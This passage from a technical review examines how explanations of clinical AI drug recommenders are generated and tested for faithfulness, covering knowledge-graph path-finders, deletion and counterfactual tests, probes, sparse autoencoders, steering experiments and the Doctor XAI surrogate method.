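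The prototype adjusts each explanation to its reader. Each concept has a complexity score and an importance score, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The explanation includes the concepts at both ends of the chain, any concept whose complexity is between the user's rating and two points above it, and any concept whose importance is at least two points above the rating.

One chain of eight concepts leads from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones. A user with a rating of 3 learns that the gland causes high blood calcium, which causes the stones. A user with a rating of 6 gets three more steps, including the activity of the cells that break down bone. High blood calcium is too simple for this user, but the program keeps it because it is important. In the case of the man on lisinopril, the same method might leave out filter pressure when the reader is a patient and include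 it when the reader is a kidney specialist.

These shortened explanations are not misleading about the route, since the program joins the steps on either side of each gap, but they leave out uncertainty. The network assigns a certainty of only 0.6 to the step from bone breakdown to high blood calcium, and 0.5 to the step from calcium in the urine to calcium-based stones. The sample explanations state only that one thing "is caused by" the other.

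Wallis and Shortliffe also separate rules that run from cause to effect from rules that run from effect to cause. The breakdown of a fetus's red blood cells almost always raises bilirubin, a yellow pigment, in the amniotic fluid. Raised bilirubin is weaker evidence of the breakdown, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier test. Their program therefore lists these other causes when it explains the diagnosis. A causal axiom alone cannot supply the strength of the inference. By Bayes' theorem, that depends on how common each possible cause is and how often each one produces the effect:

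P(causeᵢ | effect) = P(effect | causeᵢ) P(causeᵢ) / Σⱼ P(effect | causeⱼ) P(causeⱼ)

The prototype's explanations are plausibly faithful because they state the same causal rules it reasons with. Wallis and Shortliffe list faithfulness among their requirements, along with persuading users to accept unexpected advice when it is appropriate. These two aims can conflict if the most persuasive explanation does not describe the reasoning the program followed.

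Others disagreed about how closely an explanation should follow the program. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout explained that a trace contains no justification because the programmer needs the medical reasons only while writing the code, and they do not appear in the finished program. Swartout therefore used a second program to write the advice system from medical principles and record its decisions. That record supplied the explanations for a system that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug.

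Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, made this a general requirement, citing Swartout's work. An explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the program must generate it from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. They reject text written in advance by a programmer, because the system will change and the text may no longer match it. They call this requirement "fidelity", though it is closer to faithfulness as defined earlier. Developers used their framework for several advice systems, including one that helped doctors choose treatments in a cardiac intensive care unit.

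Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, found that detailed traces suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it. They argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the actual line of reasoning and add information from outside it. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, went further when they applied the idea to machining metal parts. Their program reconstructed lines of reasoning that might justify the finished plan, rather than relying on the trace.

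An ontology-based explanation of a learned recommender's output resembles Kühn and Birk's, in that the program receives a finished answer and looks for reasons that could support it. Such an explanation cannot meet Moore and Paris's demand unless the recommender itself uses the axioms. Wick and Thompson have a good point about readers, since few doctors would want a full trace even if one existed. But they could start from an actual line of reasoning and decide what to change. A program explaining a neural network has no such line of reasoning to start from, and nobody can easily check how far its explanation differs from what the network computed.

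### Path-finders for drugs and diseases

Recent systems search much larger knowledge bases. In one graph of proteins, biological functions, drugs and diseases, nodes have an average of 31 outgoing links. If every node had exactly 31, there would be 961 two-step routes from a drug, almost 30,000 three-step routes and more than 900,000 four-step routes. Trying every route soon becomes impractical, so the program needs a way to choose promising links.

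REx, the system in Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, learns to choose by trial and error. It looks for new uses for existing drugs. A program starts at the drug, follows one link at a time, and receives a reward at the end:

reward = fidelity × relevance

"Fidelity" here is 1 if the path ends at the right disease and 0 otherwise. It has nothing to do with how well an explanation matches another model. Relevance favours unusual concepts. In its basic form, a concept v scores

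IC(v) = −log(deg(v) / |G|)

where deg(v) is the number of links attached to it and |G| is the number of links in the whole graph. In a graph of a million links, with base-10 logarithms, a concept with 100 links scores 4 and one with 10,000 links scores 2. The score of a path is the average over its links, and each link takes the average of the two concepts it joins.

The aim is to avoid reasons that are true but useless. Nunes and colleagues give the example of linking sunitinib to kidney cancer by saying that it is an anticancer agent, that anticancer agents treat cancer, and that kidney cancer is a type of cancer. For the man with nephropathy, this scoring would probably favour filter pressure over blood pressure, because blood pressure is linked to far more drugs and diseases. A concept can also be rare because few researchers have studied it. REx tries to correct for this by grouping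 similar concepts and counting links separately for each type of relation.

REx then sorts the paths by type, keeps the highest-scoring path of each type and merges them into one diagram with extra classes from medical ontologies. In Hetionet, a graph of drugs, genes and diseases, it found an average of 12 relevant paths for each drug–disease pair.

Nunes and colleagues first measured how highly REx ranked the known disease for each drug. A drug scores 1 if its known disease ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. REx averaged 0.427 on Hetionet, 0.376 on PrimeKG and 0.278 on OREGANO, a third graph. The best earlier methods they compared scored 0.402, 0.359 and 0.259, respectively. REx's scores are modest, and Nunes and colleagues acknowledge that it often finds no explanation. Rewarding relevance raised the score on Hetionet from 0.392 to 0.427 but made no difference on PrimeKG.

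They also compared the path types with types that earlier research had linked to successful drugs. They report 12 types, of which eight matched and five did not, so one of these counts must be wrong. Most of the unmatched types differed from a known type only in using "palliates" instead of "treats".

Some of the paths would be odd reasons to give in a clinic. On Hetionet, REx's paths tended to run through side effects. Its explanation for using vincristine against blood cancer relies on vinblastine, a related drug that, like vincristine, can damage hearing. On PrimeKG, many paths consisted only of "indication" links. Such a path could run from lisinopril to high blood pressure, then to another drug for high blood pressure, and then to another disease that drug treats.

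Two life-science graduates compared ten of REx's explanations with those of MINERVA, an older path-finding method, and both preferred REx's every time. The study was small, and it measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

REx predicts diseases by following paths, so a path shows part of how it reached a prediction. But Nunes and colleagues also suggest using REx to explain predictions from other methods. In that case, a path that reaches its target shows only that the graph connects the drug to the disease.

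*LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi, 2026) instead uses a language model to guide the search. Its system, TESSERA, starts from a drug and disease that the user supplies. The language model ranks the possible next links and compares unfinished paths, while a search algorithm similar to those in game-playing programs decides which path to extend. Every link must already exist in the graph, so the model cannot add new ones. Its role is therefore smaller than in systems where a language model writes the explanation.

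TESSERA was tested with three language models from 2025 on 15 drug–disease pairs from DrugMechDB, an expert-curated collection of drug mechanisms. In the table, precision is the share of TESSERA's output that matches the experts' version, and recall is the share of the experts' version that TESSERA found.

| What was compared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Direct links between concepts | 0.44 | 0.64 |
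| Complete paths, counting only those that stay within the experts' concepts | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Complete paths, counting all of them | 0.27 | 0.33 |

TESSERA usually found the right concepts, but most of its complete paths included at least one that the experts had left out. Such paths may still be correct. For benazepril, another ACE inhibitor, no complete path matched the experts', but a pharmacologist could defend either version. Both begin with the drug blocking the enzyme and lowering angiotensin II, a hormone that raises blood pressure. The experts' version continues through the kidneys' uptake of sodium and water, and TESSERA's through aldosterone, a hormone that controls that uptake.

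Jakhar and colleagues then ran the same 15 pairs on the larger graph with 31 links per node, where no expert version exists. The three language models that had guided the search also graded the results from 1 to 5, with reference material on each drug. Median scores for biological plausibility were between 3.7 and 3.9, and median conciseness scores were below 2.5. The three models agreed closely, but their grades are weak evidence of quality because they were grading the results of a search they had guided.

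Each comparison used two language models to guide the search, with the same drug, disease and graph. In 49% of comparisons, the two explanations received similar grades, but at least half of their combined links appeared in only one of them. If a hospital attached TESSERA to its lisinopril recommender, switching to a different language model could change the mechanism that doctors see, even though the recommender had not changed.

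## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A program that explains recommendations without access to the recommender would keep giving the same reasons even if the hospital replaced the recommender with one that works quite differently.

### One explanation for two models

Such an explanation is a function E(x, y, K) of the patient's record x, the recommendation y and the knowledge base K. The model is not among the inputs. If two models f₁ and f₂ both recommend y for this patient, then

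E(x, f₁(x), K) = E(x, y, K) = E(x, f₂(x), K)

no matter how each model arrived at y.

Suppose the man with diabetic nephropathy also visited a cardiologist last year. Two very small models score lisinopril for him. Each gives its score in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the drug. A fact counts as 1 if it is in the record and 0 otherwise.

Model 1: log-odds = −1 + 2.5·(cardiology visit) + 0.2·(nephropathy)

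Model 2: log-odds = −1 + 0.2·(cardiology visit) + 2.5·(nephropathy)

Both sums come to 1.7, which gives a probability of 0.85, so both models recommend lisinopril. The explanation program prints the same chain for both, from lisinopril through filter pressure to nephropathy. But deleting nephropathy from the record lowers model 1's probability only to 0.82, and model 2's to 0.31. The explanation names the diagnosis that most affected model 2's recommendation, whereas model 1 relies mainly on a learned association between seeing a cardiologist and getting lisinopril.

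A doctor who doesn't know which model the hospital runs learns nothing about that from the explanation, because it would appear either way. In terms of probability, the odds between the models stay where they were:

P(model 1 | x, y, E) / P(model 2 | x, y, E) = P(model 1 | x, y) / P(model 2 | x, y)

A better ontology doesn't help, because K contains medical statements and nothing about either model. The explanation can still be right. It happens to cite the right diagnosis for model 2, but nobody could tell that by reading it.

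Across many patients, the two models' explanations would differ, but doctors could learn just as much from the recommendations alone. For a patient with nephropathy and no cardiology visit, for example, model 1 gives lisinopril 0.31 and model 2 gives it 0.82, so only doctors using model 2 would see the drug recommended and explained. To get evidence about how a model processed one patient's record, a tester has to run the model on altered versions of that record or examine its internal numbers.

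### Deleting or keeping what the explanation cites

Let f(x) be the probability the model gives the recommended drug and J the inputs the explanation cites. Write x∖J for the record without those inputs and x_J for a record with nothing else. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖J)

sufficiency gap = f(x) − f(x_J)

If the explanation cites the inputs the model relied on, deleting those inputs should lower the score a lot, and deleting everything else should lower it very little.

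| Testing "because of nephropathy" | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the full record | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Score without nephropathy | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Score with only nephropathy | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Sufficiency gap | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The two measures mirror each other here because the models have only two inputs, but they can differ when a model uses hundreds of codes. A model that recommends lisinopril to everybody has a sufficiency gap of zero for any explanation, so a tester needs both measures. It also helps to delete the same number of randomly chosen codes as a comparison, since removing almost anything from a record can change the score slightly.

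Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, use versions of these measures for groups of patients. For classifiers, they measure the share of a group whose predicted class changes after the deletion or retention. Measuring each group separately can reveal differences that an average over all patients would hide. They recount an illustration from earlier work in which explanations for men showed that a model relied on an irrelevant feature, so doctors could overrule it. But the explanations for women cited sensible clinical signs, and doctors trusted the bad predictions. Cornelis and colleagues also prove that two equally accurate models can score differently on these measures, so a model's accuracy does not indicate how good its explanations are.

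Knowledge-based explanations are difficult to test in their own way because most of their content has no counterpart in the patient's record. The chain for the man with nephropathy uses four axioms, but the only patient fact in it is his diagnosis. The record has no code for the pressure in his kidneys' filters, so a tester can't delete it. Deleting the diagnosis can show whether the model responded to it, but not whether filter pressure had anything to do with the response.

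Deletion also creates unrealistic patient records. Without the nephropathy code, the man's record would still show protein in his urine, declining kidney function and appointments at a kidney clinic. The model may have seen few such records in training, so its score could drop more because the record is unusual than because the code is important. Retention creates even less realistic records because it leaves one diagnosis and no age, test results or drugs.

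Correlated codes cause the opposite error. Suppose the man also has a general code for chronic kidney disease, and a third model scores lisinopril by

log-odds = −1 + 2.7·(nephropathy or chronic kidney disease)

This model's output for the patient is 0.85. It stays at 0.85 if the tester deletes either of the two codes, but falls to 0.27 if the tester deletes both. A tester who deleted only one code at a time would wrongly conclude that his kidneys were irrelevant to the output.

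An ontology's is-a links identify every code under chronic kidney disease, so the tester can delete them together, but they don't identify the blood tests and prescriptions that also indicate the diagnosis. Cornelis and colleagues describe a similar case with a model that detects pneumonia perfectly from chest X-ray findings. Adding the white blood cell count leaves the model's accuracy unchanged but splits the importance between the two inputs, which makes it less clear what drives the prediction.

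### Changing a fact

Instead of deleting a fact, a tester can replace it with another plausible one. For a change from a to b, the effect is

f(x) − f(x with b in place of a)

Race is convenient to test this way because changing it takes only a word or two. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, edited short hospital histories so that the same patient was either African-American or white. They then asked two small Gemma-2 language models from Google yes-or-no questions whose answers should not have depended on the patient's race. Race affected the answers in all five comparisons. The largest effect was on whether the history suggested a risk of uterine fibroids, where the log-odds of "yes" were 0.51 higher for the African-American version. A shift of that size would raise a probability of 50% to 62%.

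The effects varied in direction. The smaller model favoured Black patients when deciding whether to give pain medication, while the larger one favoured white patients. A counterfactual result therefore applies only to the model and question tested, and testers can't assume it holds for the next version of the model.

Diagnoses are harder to change in a record than race because they affect many other entries. *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) treats a symptom as an abstract concept that helps to generate the text of a note, alongside other concepts that may share hidden causes with it. The tester wants to measure the concept's effect on the model's prediction, not its effect on the patient. If the tester replaces the man's nephropathy code with one for diabetic eye disease but leaves his kidney tests unchanged, the result measures the model's response to the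 code. If the tester changes the tests too, the result is closer to the model's response to the disease. Either can be worth knowing, but the tester has to say which one the figure describes.

Another problem is that editing a fact in free text also changes the wording. *PSF-Med* (2026) studies medical image models that change their answers when someone rephrases the question. If an edit flips such a model's answer, that is only weak evidence that the changed fact caused the flip, unless the tester has also tried rewordings that keep the meaning the same.

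### Random weights and planted recommendations

Other tests check whether an explanation depends on the model at all. The tester replaces the trained weights θ with random weights θ′, which destroys everything the model learned, and compares

E(x, y, K, f_θ) with E(x, y, K, f_θ′)

If the two explanations match, they do not depend on what the model learned. An explanation of the form E(x, y, K) must fail this test if the tester keeps y the same. If y can change, a randomised recommender would usually propose different drugs, the program would print different reasons for them, and the explanations would appear to depend on the weights.

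Passing the test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. If a program added the average of the model's weights to the end of its chain about ACE inhibitors, its explanations would change with every new set of weights but would be no more faithful than before.

The tester can also ask for reasons for a recommendation that the model never made. Suppose the program receives propranolol for the man with nephropathy, as though the recommender had chosen it. An ontology would readily supply the reason that propranolol lowers blood pressure. A simple measure over many patients is

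acceptance gap = P(a reason appears | real recommendation) − P(a reason appears | planted one)

If a program found reasons for 90% of real recommendations and 85% of planted ones, doctors could infer almost nothing from the fact that it had found a reason.

A large gap is harder to interpret. Even a program with no access to the model would find no chain from lisinopril to a broken wrist, because the knowledge base contains none. This result supports the knowledge base as a source of medical justification, but it doesn't show that the program's explanations match the model. Planted errors also differ from the model's own. If the recommender itself proposes lisinopril for a man whose throat once swelled on ramipril, that recommendation has a faithful explanation, which should show that the earlier reaction had no effect on the score. A program that declined to explain the recommendation might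 be safer, but it would tell the doctor less about the model.

Some designs allow more specialised checks, such as measuring a surrogate model's fidelity or altering the knowledge graph that a recommender takes as input. All of these methods examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Two networks that gave identical outputs for every possible record would therefore get identical results, even if one represented kidney disease internally and the other had stored thousands of separate cases. That difference wouldn't matter for many purposes, but it matters when an explanation describes steps between the input and the output, as a chain of axioms does.

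### Looking for a concept with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that a tester trains to predict a concept from a network's intermediate numbers, h:

P(concept | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w and b are the probe's weights, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that testers restrict probes to simple functions to avoid trivial results. A powerful probe could itself compute the concept from any numbers that preserved enough of the record.

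Even a simple probe can cheat by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which the tester gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The quantity of interest is then

selectivity = accuracy on the concept − accuracy on the random labels

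The tester could assign each diagnosis code at random to group A or group B. If the probe learned those groups as easily as it learned "kidney disease", its success on "kidney disease" would be weak evidence of how the network represents that disease.

Probes can find much more information in a model than its answers reveal. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose language model, 400 cases that physicians had labelled as hazardous or harmless. The model flagged 65 of the 144 hazardous cases (45%) in its answers. The best probe of its internal numbers separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

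Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. But an AUC and a detection rate are on different scales, and the mix of cases may have raised the probe's AUC. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patients' messages. A probe that could only distinguish the physician's writing from the patients' would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The actual probe scored considerably higher, so it probably detected hazards too, though how well is unclear.

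### Sparse autoencoders and ICD codes

A probe finds only the concepts its designer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that learns to rebuild h from a few entries in a large dictionary:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the others to zero, and training brings ĥ as close to h as possible. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains that ordinary autoencoders usually compress their input, while sparse ones expand it and let only a few entries be active at once. Each entry of z is called a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the records or passages that activate it most.

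Those names depend on the text researchers look at. One Gemma-2 feature had the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". When Ahsan and Wallace checked it on hospital notes, it responded to heart valve replacements.

The dictionary may also be at the wrong level of detail for an ontology. *Glyph* (2026), which extracts 8,192 features from models of clinical data, notes that standard sparse autoencoders tend to split concepts finely and neglect broader ones in the clinical hierarchy. A dictionary might contain features for several kinds of nephropathy but none for chronic kidney disease, even if the network treats all those kinds alike. *Glyph* counters this with a nested dictionary, in which the smaller parts have to capture the broader concepts.

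*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) examines FlatASCEND, a network trained on coded health records. Close to the input, 45.7% of the features responded to a single code. Six layers later, the average feature responded to about 30 codes. One later feature covered benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which intensive-care doctors combine to sedate patients on ventilators. An explanation worded in chemical classes would not capture this grouping, which reflects how doctors use the drugs.

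The features were also unstable. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained the autoencoder three times from different random starting points, only 21% of the features at that layer recurred. The features also lost information. On one set of intensive-care records, a classifier that used the first 48 hours of data predicted death with an AUC of 0.914 from the network's original numbers, 0.836 from the features, and 0.864 from simple counts of the codes in the record. An explanation written in terms of these features could therefore leave out something the network used.

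Two studies from 2026 match features to ICD codes. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) worked with models that read discharge notes from intensive care and predict death within 30 days. A language model described each feature from the ten passages that activated it most, then chose ICD-10 codes from a list retrieved from the code database, which kept it from inventing codes. About half of the features received at least one code. No clinician checked the labels, and a feature may have no code simply because it doesn't describe a disease, as with "walks independently".

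In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) grouped 8,617 discharge summaries by main diagnosis into 17 broad ICD-9 chapters, then looked for features that distinguished each chapter in 11 open language models. At the best layer of each model, the best single features reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A full probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the 11 models.

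There are two reasons to be cautious about those figures. The summaries included the section headed "Discharge Diagnosis", so the models could read the diagnosis rather than infer it. Also, the names and code ranges in the published chapter list don't match from the seventh chapter on. For example, the list gives the circulatory system the range 460–519, which covers respiratory disease in ICD-9. If the researchers sorted the notes by those ranges, up to 11 of the 17 chapters are misnamed. The features would still separate real groups of notes, but their match to named concepts would be less certain.

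### Changing a concept inside the model

A concept that a probe can read may have no influence on the output. The remedy described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* is to remove the direction that the probe found and measure how the model's performance changes. With a direction v of length 1, the tester can remove a concept or strengthen it:

removal: h′ = h − (h·v)v

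steering: h′ = h + αv

The network then continues from h′ as if it had computed those numbers itself.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues steered each model towards the correct chapter while it chose among the 17. In the four Qwen models that could do the task properly, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.04 to 0.07, from starting values between 0.38 and 0.58. The Gemma models gained less than 0.02, and for two of them the confidence interval included zero. Random directions of the same size raised the probability much less or lowered it. Adding the direction that most directly favours the correct answer letter did not reproduce the effect, so this trivial shortcut does not explain it.

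The chapters were almost equally easy to read at every layer, but steering worked well only at some. In one Qwen model, the difference between the strongest and weakest steering was 0.283 at some layers and 0.022 at others where the concept was just as easy to read. II-Medical-8B, a version of Qwen adapted for medicine, is a more extreme case. It gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and scored 6.2%, barely above chance, although its internal numbers separated the chapters more clearly than those of any other model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar split in two other model families, where encoding a concept and generating the output relied on separate circuits.

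Steering shows how strengthening a concept inside a model can change its output, but not how much the model relied on that concept beforehand. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature in each Gemma-2 model that responded to mentions of Black patients, and also to cocaine use and incarceration. Strengthening it raised the share of patients classified as likely to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race. Yet when the researchers removed every race-related feature they had found, the log-odds for the earlier clinical questions changed by at most 2.9%. The racial gap remained in all five comparisons, though it was slightly smaller in two.

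The edits to the histories had already shown that race affected those answers, so the failed removal doesn't mean the models weren't using race. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, race is spread across many features inside the network and mixed with clinical concepts, the same kind of problem that correlated codes cause.

Removal can work better when the model is smaller and the task narrower. For each feature j, Mu and Chen estimate how far the log-odds of death, s, would fall without it:

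A_j = Σ_t z_{t,j} (∇_t s · d_j) ≈ s(h) − s(h without feature j)

Here t runs over the words of the note, z_{t,j} is the feature's activity at word t, d_j is its direction in the dictionary, and ∇_t s is the rate at which s changes with the network's numbers at that word. On 30 notes, the estimates ranked the features almost exactly as actually removing them did (rank correlation 0.976). In one version of the model, palliative care pushed the prediction towards death most strongly (+0.18), and walking independently pushed it away (−0.29). Blocking features tied to mortality during training made the predictions worse, while blocking the same number of features tied to note templates and other formatting improved them, which is good evidence that the model used both kinds.

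In *PSF-Med*, removing the contribution of a single feature tied to a question's phrasing recovered 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no" on average, but fully reversed only 15% of the changed answers.

The hazard study had far less success. Basu and colleagues identified 3,695 features associated with hazards in Qwen 2.5 7B and set the top 20 to the levels typical of hazards the model had detected. None of the model's answers changed. This may be because the autoencoder was hardly sparse, with about 1,455 features active for each word, compared with 64 in Mu and Chen's. Pushing the model along a direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones worked better at high strength, correcting 19 of 79 missed hazards but undoing 4 of 65 correct detections.

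The researchers also tested Steerling-8B, a language model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. Switching off the 20 concepts most relevant to each hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards and spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29. Although the concepts had medical names and were part of the computation, it made no clear difference in this experiment which ones they switched off.

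### From a concept to an axiom

Suppose all of these tests succeed for the man with nephropathy. A probe finds his diagnosis inside the network, the same probe fails on random labels, and removing the concept lowers lisinopril's score from 0.85 to 0.31. The tester has shown that the network's representation of nephropathy raises the score. The explanation contains more than that, since it also includes the two causal axioms about filter pressure. A network could pass every test with either of these internal routes:

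nephropathy → lisinopril

nephropathy and ACE inhibitor → lower filter pressure → slower disease → lisinopril

The shorter route needs only the prescribing habits in the training data.

An axiom is a general statement, so a network that uses one should behave consistently across the cases the axiom covers. If a tester could weaken the link between ACE inhibitors and filter pressure inside the network, the scores of lisinopril, ramipril and benazepril should all fall for patients with chronic kidney disease and stay about the same for patients who only have high blood pressure. Blocking the representation of filter pressure should have the same effect, and the diagnosis should still be readable from the network. A network that had learned a separate association for each drug would show neither pattern.

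Evidence on inclusion axioms is indirect and not very encouraging. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the ten best features for each chapter on shorter texts. In the Qwen models, the bare name of a diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction", activated only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten on average. They reasonably interpret this as a sign that the features respond to a patient's whole story and not just to disease names. But a heart attack is a circulatory disease with or without a story, so a network that applied the inclusion axiom through these features should activate them for the name as well.

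*Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge* (Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Gemma-2 9B represents causal axioms about which drugs cause which harms. The reference set had 165 drug-harm pairs with good evidence of causation and 234 with none. A linear classifier that received only features of the drug's name reached AUCs of 0.957 for kidney injury, 0.902 for liver injury, 0.954 for heart attack and 0.963 for bleeding in the gut. Shuffling the labels showed that these results were unlikely to be due to chance. For three of the four harms, the classifier did significantly better than the model's own yes-or-no answers.

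However, the classifier learned the causal labels from the researchers. It could have succeeded by recognising families of drugs, because related drugs often share side effects, even if the network does not link a drug to a harm when it gives advice. One feature in the kidney classifier was labelled "references to footwear or ankle attributes". Berkowitz and colleagues suggest a connection through mobility or circulation, but the label might also be wrong or the feature irrelevant. They did not change any features to see whether the model's answers would also change.

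Sainsbury and colleagues tried this with a causal relation. Warfarin slows clotting and so raises the INR, a blood test of clotting time, and the records that FlatASCEND generates for patients on warfarin show a modest rise. If the network produces that rise through its representation of a high INR, removing the features for high INR should shrink the rise. The researchers ran four versions of the experiment on 200 patients, each with 10 to 20 sets of randomly chosen features for comparison. In two versions, removing or weakening the INR features reduced the rise by more than the random sets did on average. The largest reduction was 0.140, compared with an average of 0.055 for the random sets. In the third version the rise grew, and in the fourth it shrank slightly while the random sets increased it. All four results fell within the range that the random sets produced.

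## Explanations fitted to the model's outputs and worded with an ontology

Probing or steering a network requires access to its internal numbers. A hospital that buys a recommender may only be able to send it records and read its outputs, but that is enough to fit a surrogate model that copies those outputs. An ontology can help developers choose the records for fitting the surrogate, choose the questions if the surrogate is a decision tree, or word the resulting explanation.

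### Doctor XAI

*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) presents an early system of this kind, built to explain Doctor AI, a neural network from 2016. Doctor AI predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from the sequence of earlier visits. Its developers trained it on 260,000 patients, and its 30 highest-ranked diagnoses included 79% of those doctors then recorded.

Panigutti and colleagues retrained the network on a much smaller set of intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database. Its top ten predictions included 35% of the next visit's diagnoses, while listing each patient's most frequent earlier diagnoses would have included 38%. The network was therefore a weak predictor, but the surrogate only has to copy its predictions, whether or not they are correct.

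To explain the predictions for one patient, the program first looks for similar patients. It compares two ICD-9 codes by their positions in the hierarchy, using a measure called Wu-Palmer similarity:

WuP(c₁, c₂) = 2d(L, R) / (d(c₁, L) + d(c₂, L) + 2d(L, R))

Here R is the root of the hierarchy, L is the closest ancestor that the two codes share, and d counts the links between two points. For example, 276.1 (low sodium) and 276.2 (acidosis) are each one link below their parent, 276. If that parent is three links below the root, the two codes have a similarity of 6/(1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75. Two codes that share only the root have a similarity of 0.

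The distance between two visits is the minimum total weight of the edits needed to turn one list of codes into the other. Adding or deleting a code has a weight of 1, and replacing one has a weight of 1 − WuP, so replacing low sodium with acidosis has a weight of 0.25. Dynamic time warping then compares whole histories. It can match one visit with several, so two patients can count as similar even if their illnesses progressed at different speeds.

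The program makes synthetic patients from the k nearest patients. It picks a code at random from a patient's history and masks every code there that has the same parent. One example patient has seven different codes over four visits: 276.1, 276.2, 276.4, 507, 530, 530.1 and 530.19. Masking codes individually would allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, many of which would delete one code and leave a close relative in place. The seven codes have only three parents, so masking by parent allows 2³ = 8 combinations.

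This reduces the problem of correlated codes, but only when the codes are in the same branch of the hierarchy. ICD-9 records diabetic nephropathy with two codes, one under diabetes (250) and one under kidney disease (583). If the program masked either branch, the code in the other branch would still reveal the diagnosis.

Doctor AI then labels each synthetic patient with its ten most likely diagnosis groups out of 272. A decision tree cannot take a sequence of visits as input, so the program turns each code into a number by adding 1/2 if the code appears in the last visit, 1/4 if it appears in the one before, 1/8 if it appears in the one before that, and so on. It trains the tree on these numbers and Doctor AI's labels. The explanation is the list of conditions on the path that the original patient follows through the tree.

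In one example, the patient had a score of 0.25 for acute kidney failure, and the tree's threshold was 0.12. An appearance in the third-to-last visit adds 0.125, so the condition means roughly "acute kidney failure in at least one of the last three visits". The rule uses ICD-9 codes and contains no causal axioms. A doctor can learn from it which past diagnoses go with the prediction, but not why they would matter medically.

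### Did the ontology improve the copy?

Panigutti and colleagues explained predictions for 1,000 randomly chosen patients using the method above and two variants. The first variant found neighbours in the same way but created synthetic patients by drawing a random number for each code from a normal distribution fitted to the neighbours. The second also used random numbers, but chose neighbours by how many codes they shared with the patient, ignoring the hierarchy.

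Fidelity in this study is an F1 score, which measures the overlap between two sets of predictions:

fidelity = 2 × (diagnoses predicted by both) / (diagnoses predicted by the network + diagnoses predicted by the tree)

| How the program found neighbours and made synthetic patients | 10 neighbours | 30 neighbours | 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9 hierarchy, masking by parent | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
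| ICD-9 hierarchy, random numbers | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Shared codes, random numbers | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

With ten neighbours, the mean was 0.89 with the ontology and 0.77 without it. With 50, the difference almost disappeared (0.79 against 0.78).

Even the larger difference is hard to interpret, because the researchers tested the trees on different data. They measured fidelity on synthetic patients held back from training, and they describe no test set common to the three methods. Each tree was therefore tested on the kind of data it was trained on, such as masked patients or random numbers.

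The researchers also trained trees directly on the real neighbours, with no synthetic patients. The first two methods choose the same real neighbours, so their trees should be practically identical. Yet with ten neighbours, these trees scored 0.81 on the masked patients and 0.70 on the random ones. The masked patients were apparently easier to predict, and this difference of 0.11 is about as large as the whole gap between 0.89 and 0.77. The ontology may still have produced better trees, but showing this would require testing all the trees on the same patients, preferably real ones.

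The figures are also erratic. Without the ontology, fidelity fell from 0.77 to 0.47 and then rose to 0.78 as the number of neighbours increased. With 30 neighbours, the method without the ontology scored 0.69 when trained on real patients and 0.47 when trained on synthetic ones, although the paper concludes that training on synthetic patients improves fidelity.

A second measure, called "hit", compares the tree's and the network's predictions for the patient whose case is being explained. Every tree trained on synthetic patients scored at least 0.98, but if the measure covers all 272 diagnosis groups, even a tree that predicted no diagnoses would score 1 − 10/272 = 0.96.

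### What high fidelity shows

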